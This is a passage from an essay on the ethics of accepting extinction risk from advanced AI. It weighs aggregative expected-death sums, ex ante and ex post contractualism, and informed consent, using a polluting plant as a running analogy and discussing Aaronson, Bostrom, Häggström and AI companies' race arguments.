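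There is a second dispute, about who counts as a person affected. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Häggström reports a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people (ten million billion) could yet live on Earth. Counting them, a one-in-a-million risk costs

10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10, or 10 billion expected lives.

With numbers like these, the interests of people alive today are a tiny share of the total. Even if AI could save all 8 billion of them from certain death, that alone would not justify an extra one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

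People who count future generations say that a life matters equally whenever it is lived. Their opponents answer that if humanity dies out, those generations will never exist, so they have no interests to weigh. Häggström has some sympathy for the first view, but he now thinks appealing to it is impractical and unnecessary, because the lives of people already alive are reason enough to act. Given his estimate of the danger, that is surely correct. Whether to count future people becomes important when people now alive also stand to benefit enormously.

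### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023) as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

Many readers took this for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was not, but he also put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, which probably added to the confusion. He later joked, in *On being wrong about AI*, that he got the estimate by taking the geometric mean of his worried friends' 50% and his other friends' 0.1%. He has since moved towards the worried friends' view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone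 Dies*, he admits that he failed to see as far ahead as they did and says he should update.

A Faust parameter is one person's preference. For 8 billion people, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths. If everyone's interests count equally, Aaronson's curiosity counts no more than the indifference of a farmer who has never wondered about quantum gravity and would accept no risk to understand it. An equal-weight threshold would have to reflect what everyone stands to gain and lose, and it could be much higher or lower than 2%.

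But suppose 2% were the right limit. As Häggström points out, it would have to cover AI development as a whole, because if it applied to GPT-5 it would presumably apply again to GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from other companies. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of a catastrophe after n releases is 1 − 0.98^n:

- 10 releases: 18%
- 35 releases: 51%
- 100 releases: 87%

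If each new model release carried a 2% risk of human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Six companies that each released three models a year would pass that number within two years. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. If one hidden fact, such as whether a training method works, determines the outcome for every model, surviving the first release is good evidence about the rest, and the total could stay close to 2%. This is less reassuring if later models are much more capable, since a method that controls a weak system could fail on a strong one. Counting releases also leaves out some of the danger. Häggström notes that companies have to run a new model internally to test it, so it can cause harm before they decide whether to release it.

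### What would happen otherwise?

All these sums compare a world with the risk to a baseline without it. The comparison is simple for the plant, because closing it changes nothing else. It is much less clear what would happen if an AI company stopped. Down To Earth lists three reasons developers give for continuing: the benefits outweigh the risks, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and rivals would build it anyway. The second is a reason to build some systems for study, but it does not by itself justify building them as fast as possible or selling them to everyone.

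The benefits might include protection from other dangers. Aaronson thought that, even before AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was far above 2%, because of threats such as nuclear war and climate change. Suppose it is 10%, and that AI would halve it but bring a 2% risk of its own. The total risk with AI is then

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%,

so building AI makes humanity safer. If AI's own risk is 10%, the total rises to 14.5% and building it is a mistake. The break-even point is just over 5%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* arrives at a similar range: a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more than that, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone.

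Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to ordinary death. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. It is easy to see how. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average, and that those who survived the arrival of superintelligence would live another 400. Their life expectancy goes up if

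(1 − p) × 400 > 40,

which is true for any extinction risk p below 90%.

Bostrom's result depends almost entirely on the 400 years, and nobody knows whether superintelligence could deliver them. He also counts only people who already exist, and he stresses that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. If the 10^16 future people count too, his result reverses. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. A surgeon would ask for the patient's consent first, but on the aggregative view that makes no difference.

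Both calculations compare building AI now with never building it, which leaves out the option of building it later. If AI would halve a 10% risk per century, waiting ten years adds about half a percentage point of risk. The delay is worth it if another decade of safety research would reduce AI's own risk by more than that, say from 2% to 1%. If AI would also end ordinary death, roughly 600 million people would die during the delay. Counting only people alive now, the delay would then have to reduce AI's risk by around 8 percentage points, which is impossible if that risk starts at 2% but might be possible if it starts at 25%.

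The race argument changes the baseline more drastically. Suppose that if the plant's owner gives up his site, a rival will build a dirtier plant there that kills 15 neighbours a year and helps the same patients. By staying, the owner now saves five neighbours a year. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for dropping its pledge to halt development. If rivals alone would create a 10% risk of extinction, and a careful company reduces it to 9% by taking some of their business, its participation prevents 80 million expected deaths. But if the company makes everyone hurry and the risk rises to 11%, it causes 80 million expected deaths. Rivals would build AI anyway in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't show whether the company's participation reduces the risk.

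An AI company that disclaims a risk because its rivals would have created it anyway also loses its claim to most of the benefits. Gilles recounts an American case from 1871 in which a man called Eckert died while rescuing a child from a train. The legal scholar Henry Terry argued that the value of the attempt depended on how much it improved the child's chances, so it was worth nothing if the child would have escaped anyway. Likewise, if the company's rivals would have built the same systems, they would have found the same medicines, and the company can't take credit for the cures.

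The claim that "someone else would do it" is sometimes false, or true only because people keep acting on it. Häggström recalls that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group set out to be the responsible one and added another competitor to the race. People also don't always build what they can. Aaronson mentions that engineers could have used nuclear explosions to redirect rivers, but that governments decided in the 1960s not to normalise this.

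The argument can also be true for each company but fail for all of them together. Suppose either of two companies alone would create an 8% risk of extinction, and both together would create a 10% risk. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped, the risk would fall by only two percentage points. Those two claims cover four of the ten points, and neither company takes responsibility for the other six. If both stopped, the risk would fall to zero. So a company that cannot influence its rival should use the two-point figure, but a government that could stop both should use the full ten, and so should the companies if they could agree to stop together. Häggström compares their behaviour to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players would do better if neither betrayed the other. He adds that "an explanation for a behavior is not automatically an excuse for it".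 For example, a company that lobbies against rules that would bind its rivals has little right to cite those rivals as its reason for continuing.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, a man who would pursue it more enthusiastically will take the job. Williams thought that adding up consequences missed something important about why George might refuse. On the equal-weight view, George should take the job, but only because he would do less damage than the other man, so the justification no longer holds if he works just as hard to keep his position.

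## Can the risk be justified to each person who bears it?

Adding up lives favours the plant by 50 to 10. A neighbour could accept these figures and still ask why gains to strangers justify putting her at risk. Contractualism starts from her question. It holds that an act is permissible only if it follows principles that no affected individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists also treat people as equals, but they compare individual complaints one at a time instead of adding them together.

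### Scanlon's test

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under heavy equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving agonising electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left. If we add up pleasures and pains, the lost enjoyment of enough viewers would outweigh Jones's agony. Scanlon thinks the size of the audience is irrelevant. No single viewer would lose anything close to what Jones is suffering, so Jones could reasonably reject a principle that left him there.

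To apply the test to a risky technology, we compare the complaint of the person whom permission would burden most with that of the person whom a ban would burden most. Whether people actually object doesn't matter. A neighbour can't block a plant just because she dislikes the look of its chimney, and anyone the plant endangers has a complaint even if he is too timid to voice it.

### When to measure the complaint

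Contractualists disagree about which of two complaints against the plant counts. A neighbour could complain that it raises her chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Someone could also complain, on behalf of one of the ten or so people the plant kills, that it killed him.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines ex ante contractualism as the view that people should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on what a person can expect before the outcome is known. Aaron James, Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick have defended versions of this view. Ex post contractualists do not discount for probability, so an unlikely death counts as much as a likely one. Suikkanen points out that Scanlon's theory originally took this form.

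Judged ex ante, the plant fails:

- if it runs, each neighbour's chance of death goes up by 10 in a million;
- if it closes, each outsider's chance of death goes up by 1 in a million.

The neighbour's complaint is ten times as strong as each patient's. The plant saves 40 more people a year than it kills, but that makes no difference to the test. The plant would fail even if its medicine reached 5 billion people and saved 5,000 of them a year, because each patient's yearly chance of being saved would still be 1 in a million.

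This protects a few people from bearing a large risk for the benefit of many, but it doesn't protect large groups from small individual risks. If the numbers were swapped, 50 million neighbours might each bear a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, while 1 million patients each gained a 1 in 100,000 chance of being saved. The plant would kill fifty people a year and save ten, yet it would pass, because a patient denied its benefit would have a stronger complaint than any neighbour exposed to its risk. An ex ante contractualist could reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. That is plausible, but killing would have to be at least ten times worse to change the verdict.

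Judged ex post, the people who would die because of the original plant and those who would die without it have equally strong complaints, so ex post contractualists need a rule for how numbers count. Scanlon suggested using numbers as a tiebreaker. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or two, and treats the choice as though there were one on each side, the additional stranger can object that his life made no difference. Under this rule, the plant may run because it would save fifty people and kill ten. Other philosophers would toss a coin, or hold a weighted lottery that gave the plant a 5 in 6 chance of opening. So ex post contractualists may well permit the plant while ex ante contractualists forbid it, even though the ex post view sounds stricter.

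### Does the ex post test forbid too much?

The tiebreaker helps only when the complaints on each side are equally serious. Suppose the plant makes a headache pill and kills one neighbour a year. A death is worse than any headache, so the plant has to close even if the pill cures fifty million headaches.

Many people would accept that, but the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that the same reasoning also seems to require an ex post contractualist to ban air travel. Planes occasionally crash onto people on the ground, and someone who dies that way loses far more than any traveller would lose by taking the train.

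Scanlon answered that people may demand reasonable precautions from one another, but that a principle demanding more would be too confining. James Lenman argued similarly in 2008 that a driver owes a pedestrian, roughly, the kind of care consistent with aiming not to hurt him. But if contractualists consider activities one at a time, hardly any ban is as bad as death. The reply works only if they judge risky activities together, since a ban on everything that might ever kill anyone would ruin nearly everybody's life. They then need to say which activities belong together, much as Hansson needs to say what counts as a system.

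The ex ante version easily permits air travel, because a person living under a flight path faces a tiny risk and may well benefit overall from flights. It also gives a more natural answer in a case of Frick's that Rüger uses to contrast the two views. A virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a permanently damaged leg. A riskier vaccine would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise leave them unharmed. Most parents would presumably want the riskier vaccine for their own child, and the ex ante version permits it. But about 1,000 children would die, and an ex post contractualist must refuse it to everyone because a child's death is worse than a damaged leg.

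The plant can be changed to bring out the same disagreement. Suppose the medicine also reaches the neighbours, and cuts each neighbour's chance of death by 15 in a million while the emissions add 10 in a million:

15 − 10 = 5 fewer chances in a million of dying each year.

Nobody now has an ex ante complaint, but by December the emissions have still killed about ten people. An ex post contractualist gives those deaths full weight, and can permit the plant only because the medicine has saved more lives than that. If the medicine had cured a painful skin disease instead, the plant would have to close, even if every neighbour would happily accept a risk of 10 in a million to be cured.

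Here the ex ante view seems better. The owner can tell a widow that her husband had a better chance of surviving the year with the plant than without it, and that nobody could have known he would be one of the ten. This is not much comfort, but the justification refers to his interests and not just to other people's. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This would give the husband's death some weight of its own, though a contractualist would then have to decide how much risk is as bad as a given harm.

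### Statistical and identified victims

The ex ante view also has a problem, because it treats people differently according to what others know about them. The ten neighbours are statistical victims, because the owner can be confident that some people will die but doesn't know who. A miner trapped underground is an identified victim. Suppose a mining company can either rescue him or buy equipment that would cut the chance of death by 1 percentage point for each of 1,000 other miners. The equipment would save about ten lives. But the trapped miner will die unless he is rescued, while each of the others would avoid only a 1-point increase in risk, so the ex ante view favours rescuing him. Frick defends giving priority to identified lives as a matter of principle. Rüger finds this implication troubling and Frick's argument for it unsound, and concludes that contractualists should return to an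 amended ex post view.

Lotteries raise a further problem. Suppose a disease will kill a million children unless a government performs fatal experiments on 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Before the draw, the policy raises every child's chance of survival from zero to 99.9%. Frick answers with a "decomposition test", which requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable to everyone when it happens. After the draw, the government cannot justify the experiments to the 1,000 children it is about to kill. This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on whether the draw and the killing are separate steps.

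Some ex post contractualists hope to avoid such distinctions. They hold that two cases with the same expected loss deserve the same treatment if they differ only in how the possible losses are spread across outcomes. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that they can't consistently believe this. Suppose someone must do one of two things:

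- Gun: fire a six-chambered revolver, loaded with one bullet, at a person standing in front of him;
- Box: destroy a sealed box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing a person.

The expected loss is a sixth of a life either way, so if the two deserve equal treatment, he might as well toss a coin. Zameska thinks he must destroy the box. Contractualism requires justification to actual people, and the person facing the gun certainly exists. Hers is a definite standpoint, a position that somebody certainly occupies. The position of the person in the box is an indefinite standpoint, because the box may be empty. If the box is full, both people have the same complaint and either choice is justifiable. If it is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person without protecting anyone. Destroying the box is therefore justifiable whatever it contains, while firing the gun may not be.

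The argument is less convincing than it looks. If someone is in the box and the chamber is empty, destroying the box kills them, whereas firing the gun would have hurt nobody. The chance of this is 5 in 36, the same as the chance that the box is empty and the chamber loaded. Zameska has to treat ignorance about whether a person is there as more serious than ignorance about whether a person will die, which somebody inside the box would be unlikely to accept.

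If the box has a 1 in 6 chance of holding a hundred people, the argument for this priority still seems to favour destroying it to spare one person a 1 in 6 risk, with an expected loss of nearly 17 lives. Zameska attributes this troubling result to contractualists' general refusal to add up complaints, and concedes that some readers may take it as a reason to reject contractualism.

The distinction does not help the plant's neighbours. The plant is almost certain to kill at least one of them in a given year, since the chance that it kills none is only about 1 in 22,000, but it is also almost certain to save at least one patient. On Zameska's account, the trapped miner likewise has priority only to the extent that the other miners' deaths might never happen, not because his face is on the news.

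### Life expectancy and the risk of extinction

Deaths among the plant's million neighbours are largely independent, so its owner can predict roughly how many will die. Extinction from AI, by contrast, would happen to everyone or to no one. This is awkward for the ex post view because a contractualist who doesn't discount for probability has to compare the years people lose if AI kills them with the years they miss if developers stop and AI would have worked. If success would add 20 years to lives that have 40 left, the loss is larger, and even a one-in-a-trillion risk is too high. If success would add 1,000 years, the missed gain is larger, and a 99% risk is acceptable. Neither verdict is believable, so contractualists need to take probability into account somewhere.

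The ex ante test can use the same life-expectancy sum that gave a break-even risk of 90% for 40 and 400 years. In general, if a person can expect L more years without advanced AI and M more if it succeeds, and it has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, her life expectancy rises if

(1 − p) × M > L, or in other words p < 1 − L/M.

| Person | Years left without AI (L) | Years left if AI succeeds (M) | Highest risk at which she gains |
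|---|---|---|---|
| Average, one extra year | 40 | 41 | 2.4% |
| Average, 20 extra years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Average, ageing abolished | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 20-year-old, 20 extra years | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 80-year-old, 20 extra years | 8 | 28 | 71% |

The figure of 1,400 years comes from Bostrom, who supposes that new medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Average life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. The formula also works for people who doubt that lives could be that long. At Hubinger's estimate of 10%, AI would have to add about four and a half years to the average person's life to offset the risk to her.

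The last column should not be read as the risk that developers may impose, since Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise. He notes in a footnote that p could also be the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people, picked at random, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy is then 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than they have now, and nobody has an ex ante complaint. But launching it would kill almost 7.8 billion people for the sake of 240 million, which hardly anyone would call justifiable. Frick's decomposition test doesn't help if the machine picks and kills its victims in a single step. A 97% chance of extinction looks even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to carry on.

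Steuwer defends a form of contractualism that discounts complaints only by objective risk, so p must measure chances that are really open in the world, not just somebody's ignorance. Whether a training method produces a safe system might already be settled by facts that nobody has discovered. If so, the objective risk could be close to zero or close to 100%, and a developer's estimate of 10% reflects only the developer's ignorance. On this view, the developer cannot use that ignorance to discount anyone's complaint, but also cannot tell how strong the complaint is.

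### Age, wealth and waiting

Nobody is the average person, and contractualists are supposed to compare individuals. Take the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old from the table, at an extinction risk of 30%:

- the 20-year-old can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 years, a loss of 4;
- the 80-year-old can expect 0.7 × 28 = 19.6 years, a gain of 11.6.

Hansson would object that the 20-year-old does not benefit. The ex ante test is more lenient because it compares the strongest complaints. The 80-year-old would lose more years of life from a ban than the 20-year-old would lose from going ahead. But at a risk of 50%, the younger person loses 20 years and the older one gains 6, so going ahead with AI fails the test. The two complaints are equally strong at a risk of about 37%. That threshold would be lower if it is worse for developers to kill a young person than to leave an old one to die of natural causes, as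 many contractualists would say.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and the old and sick are less able to wait for the risk to fall. People in poor countries are younger, but on average they still have fewer years left. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour developing it sooner, provided the benefits reach them. Bostrom leaves aside how the gains might differ between countries, but a person-by-person test has to include those differences. If the new treatments added only one year to the life of a farmer with 40 years left, a risk of death above 2.4% would lower his life expectancy, even if a rich investor could expect to gain centuries.

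A person can also reasonably reject a launch that improves her prospects if waiting would improve them more. In another of Bostrom's models, people face a 2.5% yearly chance of death until superintelligence arrives, and safety research steadily reduces the risk from AI. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching immediately gives the average person 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years of life, compared with 40 without superintelligence. Waiting a little over nine years, until the risk is down to 19%, gives her about 910.

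But about a fifth of the people alive at the start would die in those nine years, and they could complain that an earlier launch might have saved them. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait under the same model is only eight months. Bostrom mostly favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years, during which researchers could study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause might backfire, for example by pushing the work into military programmes.

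Life expectancy is a crude measure of what people care about. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although the formula rates accepting and declining it equally. Adjusting for this makes his recommended launches somewhat later. Häggström thinks the whole approach misjudges people's preferences. He says that if you asked an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, the answer wouldn't be 95%, or 20%, or even 1%. He is probably right about the answers, but a quick reaction to such a strange question is weak evidence of what someone could reasonably reject.

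Häggström's objection about other people is stronger. Bostrom considers that an old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but suggests that this roughly cancels out because young people also love their grandparents. Häggström replies that this covers only people already alive, and that he also cares about those who will come later.

### People who are never born

A risky policy can wrong people who do not exist yet. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar, 2018) uses Scanlon's theory to argue that future people may have reasonable grounds to reject a policy that risks leaving them with badly damaged lives. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if AI caused extinction ten years from now, more than a billion of its victims would be children who do not exist today, and their complaints would be as strong as anyone's.

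The people who would have lived after the extinction are different, because they will never exist. Zameska argues that contractualists should ignore a standpoint that certainly no one will occupy, since there is nobody to whom they owe a justification. Someone who never exists has no personal reasons to reject a principle, and Scanlon's theory doesn't allow impersonal values as grounds for rejecting one. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). A contractualist can object to the early deaths and distress that extinction would cause, but not on behalf of people who would never be born. The 10^16 possible future people who outweigh everything else in some aggregative calculations therefore count for nothing in a contractualist one. For people who may or may not come to exist, Zameska tentatively suggests discounting the complaint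 by the chance that someone will exist to make it.

Many people will find this hard to believe, since the end of humanity seems much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Scanlon can partly accommodate them because he meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another. A contractualist can therefore think extinction terrible without thinking that it wrongs anyone who is never born. Bostrom had planned to include future generations in his analysis of the timing of superintelligence, but he deferred this to later work that "might never get done".

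Living people also have their own stake in humanity's survival. A woman who hopes for grandchildren, or who has spent her career on a cathedral that will take another century to finish, loses more if everyone dies than if she alone does. The life-expectancy formula omits this extra loss because it counts extinction as eight billion separate deaths. The highest acceptable risk for her is therefore lower than 1 − L/M.

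## Can people consent to a risk that falls on everyone?

Contractualists ask what people could reasonably reject, which they can work out without speaking to anyone. Doctors, however, need the patient's actual consent. Removing a man's appendix is fine if he agrees, but a surgeon who does it while he protests does him a serious wrong, even if the operation saves his life.

His agreement matters because he has a claim against other people cutting him open, and consent waives it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (2021) describes consent of this kind as releasing people from duties. According to *Consent and Normativity*, almost everyone accepts that consent can make an impermissible act permissible. If people also have a claim against being put at risk, they should be able to waive that too. Putting a plant's neighbours at risk would then wrong none of them if they had all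 agreed to it.

Nobody needs a person's consent for something she has no claim to control. A patient may care deeply about who gets the next donated kidney, but the hospital needs no permission from her to give it to someone ahead of her on the waiting list. If everyone whose health depended on the plant had a veto, the neighbours could stop the owner from running it and the 50 million patients could stop him from closing it. The neighbours' veto takes priority only if they have a right not to be poisoned and the patients have no equally strong right to the medicine.

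### What makes consent valid

In medicine, consent counts only if the patient is capable of making the decision, knows what she is agreeing to and agrees voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for how much a doctor must tell her: what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know.

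People don't always understand what they are told. Volunteers in drug trials often overestimate their chance of benefiting, and many don't grasp that they may receive a placebo. Some philosophers think the volunteers' consent is still valid if the researchers gave them a fair explanation.

Ignorance about the risk itself doesn't necessarily invalidate consent either. The first people to try a new drug can agree to take it even though nobody knows its side effects yet. So a person could in principle consent to the risk from AI without knowing whether it is 1% or 25%, as long as she knew that the developers didn't know either.

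The person consenting must also be free to say no. If a doctor threatens to neglect a patient who won't join a trial, the patient's agreement is not valid consent. Even after agreeing, volunteers in medical research can leave a trial at any time.

### When agreement is not enough

Imagine a study that enrols ten healthy adults, has a 50% chance of killing each of them, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. Most people would want an ethics committee to forbid it, even if all ten volunteers understood the odds. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* defends limits on risk in ordinary medical research but allows that a dire emergency may change what risk is acceptable.

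Even if all 8 billion people agreed to a 10% risk of extinction, their consent might not make the risk permissible. Accepting it for better office software would mean taking a risk that no research ethics committee would approve in a trial of hay fever tablets, while accepting it to abolish ageing would be more like choosing risky surgery. Nobody could withdraw, either. People cannot waive some rights, such as the right not to be enslaved, and the right to leave an experiment may be another.

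People sometimes agree to something because every other option is terrible. Some bioethicists think that a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a dangerous trial does not consent voluntarily, because he has no decent alternative. But a rich woman who must take a very unpleasant drug or die has no decent alternative either, and her doctor should obviously let her take it. Similarly, American military doctors amputated limbs to save lives after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and the patients' desperation did not make that wrong.

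One solution is to ask whether the person making the offer took away the better options. A robber who demands "your money or your life" has removed the option of keeping both, whereas the doctors in Haiti gave their patients an option they would not otherwise have had.

An AI company might ask the public to accept its work because it would reduce a risk that its rivals would create anyway. If that is true, its offer is something like the amputation. But if the company helped start the race it now offers to make safer, its offer is somewhat like the robber's.

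### The veto problem

A patient usually bears the risk of her own treatment and can refuse it without stopping anyone else's. But someone who receives a pig's kidney can accept the danger only for herself, and if the kidney carried an unknown virus, her family might catch it.

In 1983 Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed that engineers should seek informed consent. Hansson argued in 2006 that this does not work for groups. One problem is that engineers often cannot say exactly who belongs to the group. A plant's emissions drift with the wind and reach delivery drivers, visiting grandchildren and people who will move in next year. The group is easier to identify when the risk is extinction, since that would affect everyone.

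The bigger difficulty is that individual consent gives each person a veto. Suppose 99.99% of people agree to a risk, which is more support than any free election is likely to produce:

- the plant: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 neighbours refuse;
- advanced AI: 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 people refuse, roughly the population of San Francisco.

If each of a million neighbours independently had a 99.99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 × 10^−44. For unanimity to have a 50% chance, each neighbour's chance of refusing would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. For the whole world, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about 1 in 11.5 billion.

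Häggström presents this as a dilemma. If everyone has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people, and technological progress stops. If people have no veto, Hansson denies that the procedure is informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

The veto is hard to defend in the plant's case. Together, the 100 who refuse face 100 × 1/100,000 = 0.001 expected deaths a year, so the plant would kill one of them about once every thousand years. Closing it for their sake would mean 40 more deaths a year overall. The owner could also offer them houses elsewhere, and if they accepted, all 999,900 remaining neighbours would have agreed.

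The 800,000 people who refuse the risk from AI cannot avoid it by moving. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the expected deaths among them number 80,000, and a veto no longer seems so absurd. No hospital would give a man a drug with a 10% chance of killing him because 9,999 other patients had agreed to take it. The veto objection is therefore most convincing for small risks, where consent also matters least. For example, governments change speed limits without asking every driver. In medicine, the need for consent grows with the danger of the treatment, the controversy over it, the doctor's lack of supervision, and the doctor's conflicts of interest. Frontier AI would rate highly on all four.

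Hansson's most important objection is that consent lets people respond only to a finished proposal. The plant's owner can ask his neighbours to say yes or no without asking whether he should fit a filter or build somewhere else. Similarly, a worldwide vote on whether to launch a superintelligence next year would not show how many people would rather wait ten years.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius thinks some form of collective consent is possible despite the veto problem. In his view, vetoes are sometimes suitable for groups, and where they are not, a person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. For example, a man who owns a field that means nothing to him has no veto over its use if other people need it to survive.

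Applied to the plant, this might give each neighbour ten votes for every patient's one, since her added risk is ten times his benefit:

- neighbours: 1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million votes;
- patients: 50,000,000 × 1 = 50 million votes.

If everyone voted for their own survival, the patients would win by five to one, the same as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. So the vote would have the same result as adding up expected deaths, and a neighbour who objected to deciding that way could object to the vote for the same reason.

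### Why technology is harder than medicine

Besides the number of people involved, Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that patients and doctors mostly agree about what medicine is for, while people often disagree about the purpose of a technology. A patient who walks into a clinic has already accepted its basic assumptions, but opponents of 3G phone masts dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers".

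Trials also give a doctor fairly settled figures for a drug's side effects, so the patient only has to decide whether the treatment is worth the risk, and she is the best judge of that. With a new technology, people also have to debate how large the risk is. Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need a wider debate than medical ones, but that each individual should have a less decisive say in them. The call for wider debate seems right. Giving individuals less say, however, assumes that experts estimate the risk better than the public does. That is a weak reason for leaving the decision to experts when their own estimates of extinction risk vary so much.

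Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, is perhaps the closest parallel to advanced AI. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their informed consent. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong doubts that anyone could obtain it, because researchers would have to ask the whole world, explain effects they do not fully understand, and make the agreement voluntary for people who could not opt out.

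Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, go further and argue that other considerations can override a refusal to consent to solar geoengineering. That may be true when the alternative is disastrous warming. But people who cite an emergency still have to show that their remedy is better than the other options, which for AI developers include a slower programme.

### Tacit and hypothetical consent

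Nobody can get explicit consent from all 8 billion people, which is a reason to consider weaker kinds of consent. Wong, like the philosopher Douglas MacLean before him, discusses consent that others infer from people's behaviour.

A patient who sees the needle and holds out her arm has tacitly agreed to a blood test, because she knows what is about to happen, everyone understands the gesture, and she could easily have refused. John Locke thought that people likewise tacitly agree to obey a country's laws by living there and using its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

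A woman who knew about the plant and bought a cheap house beside it is a little like the patient, and the law would sometimes say that she had assumed the risk. A woman who lived there before the plant was built and now can't sell is more like Hume's passenger. Nobody can move away from the risk of AI, so everyone is in the passenger's position, and people carrying on with their lives is no sign that they accept the risk.

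People who accept an AI company's terms give some consent, but consent covers an act only under a particular description. Someone who wants help with her emails has not agreed to let the company build a superintelligence, just as a customer who buys the plant's medicine has not agreed to live next to a second plant. Even if the terms prominently mentioned extinction, she could waive only her own claim, so 4 billion people who accepted them could not consent for the other 4 billion.

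Hypothetical consent avoids the need to ask. Paramedics may treat an unconscious woman because she would presumably agree if she could. This justification works partly because she can't answer and nothing suggests that she would refuse. The plant's neighbours can answer, so the owner can find out what they think.

He might answer that they would agree if they did not know whether they were neighbours or patients. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 51 million people would lower her yearly chance of death by

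(50 − 10)/51,000,000, or about 0.8 in a million.

She would be sensible to accept, but her reason for accepting is the same 40 lives a year, divided by the number of people. That is a reason to think the plant is worthwhile, but the neighbours still have not agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same objection to hypothetical contracts, which he said were not contracts at all.

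Hypothetical consent has more force when it reflects a particular person's deepest commitments, as the philosopher David Enoch has argued. If the unconscious woman is a devout Jehovah's Witness, doctors have a reason not to give her blood, even if most patients would want it. Enoch's point does not help AI developers much, because some people's deepest commitments count against the gamble. The woman who has given her career to an unfinished cathedral would probably refuse a longer life if it came with a 10% chance that nobody would be left to finish the building.

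### People who cannot consent

More than 2 billion people alive today are children. So even if every adult agreed to the risk from AI, over a quarter of the people exposed to it would not have consented.

When parents make medical decisions for a child, they are supposed to act for the child's sake. A mother may agree to a dangerous heart operation that her son needs, but she may not expose him to the same danger to get a discount on her own treatment. By that standard, parents could accept the risk from AI for a child only if the expected benefit to the child outweighed it, and the child usually has more years to lose than they do.

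People who have not been born yet have no parents to speak for them, and Wong notes that a strict demand for their consent is impossible to meet. Developers still can't treat them however they like. They have to take more care because these people can't consent, just as a surgeon has to take more care with a baby than with an adult who can ask questions and walk out.

### Technology as an experiment on society

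Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why the iPhone wasn't tested like a cancer drug. A drug company would have had to run a decade of trials before selling the drug, but Apple could start selling phones right away, even though the effects of everyone carrying one were uncertain.

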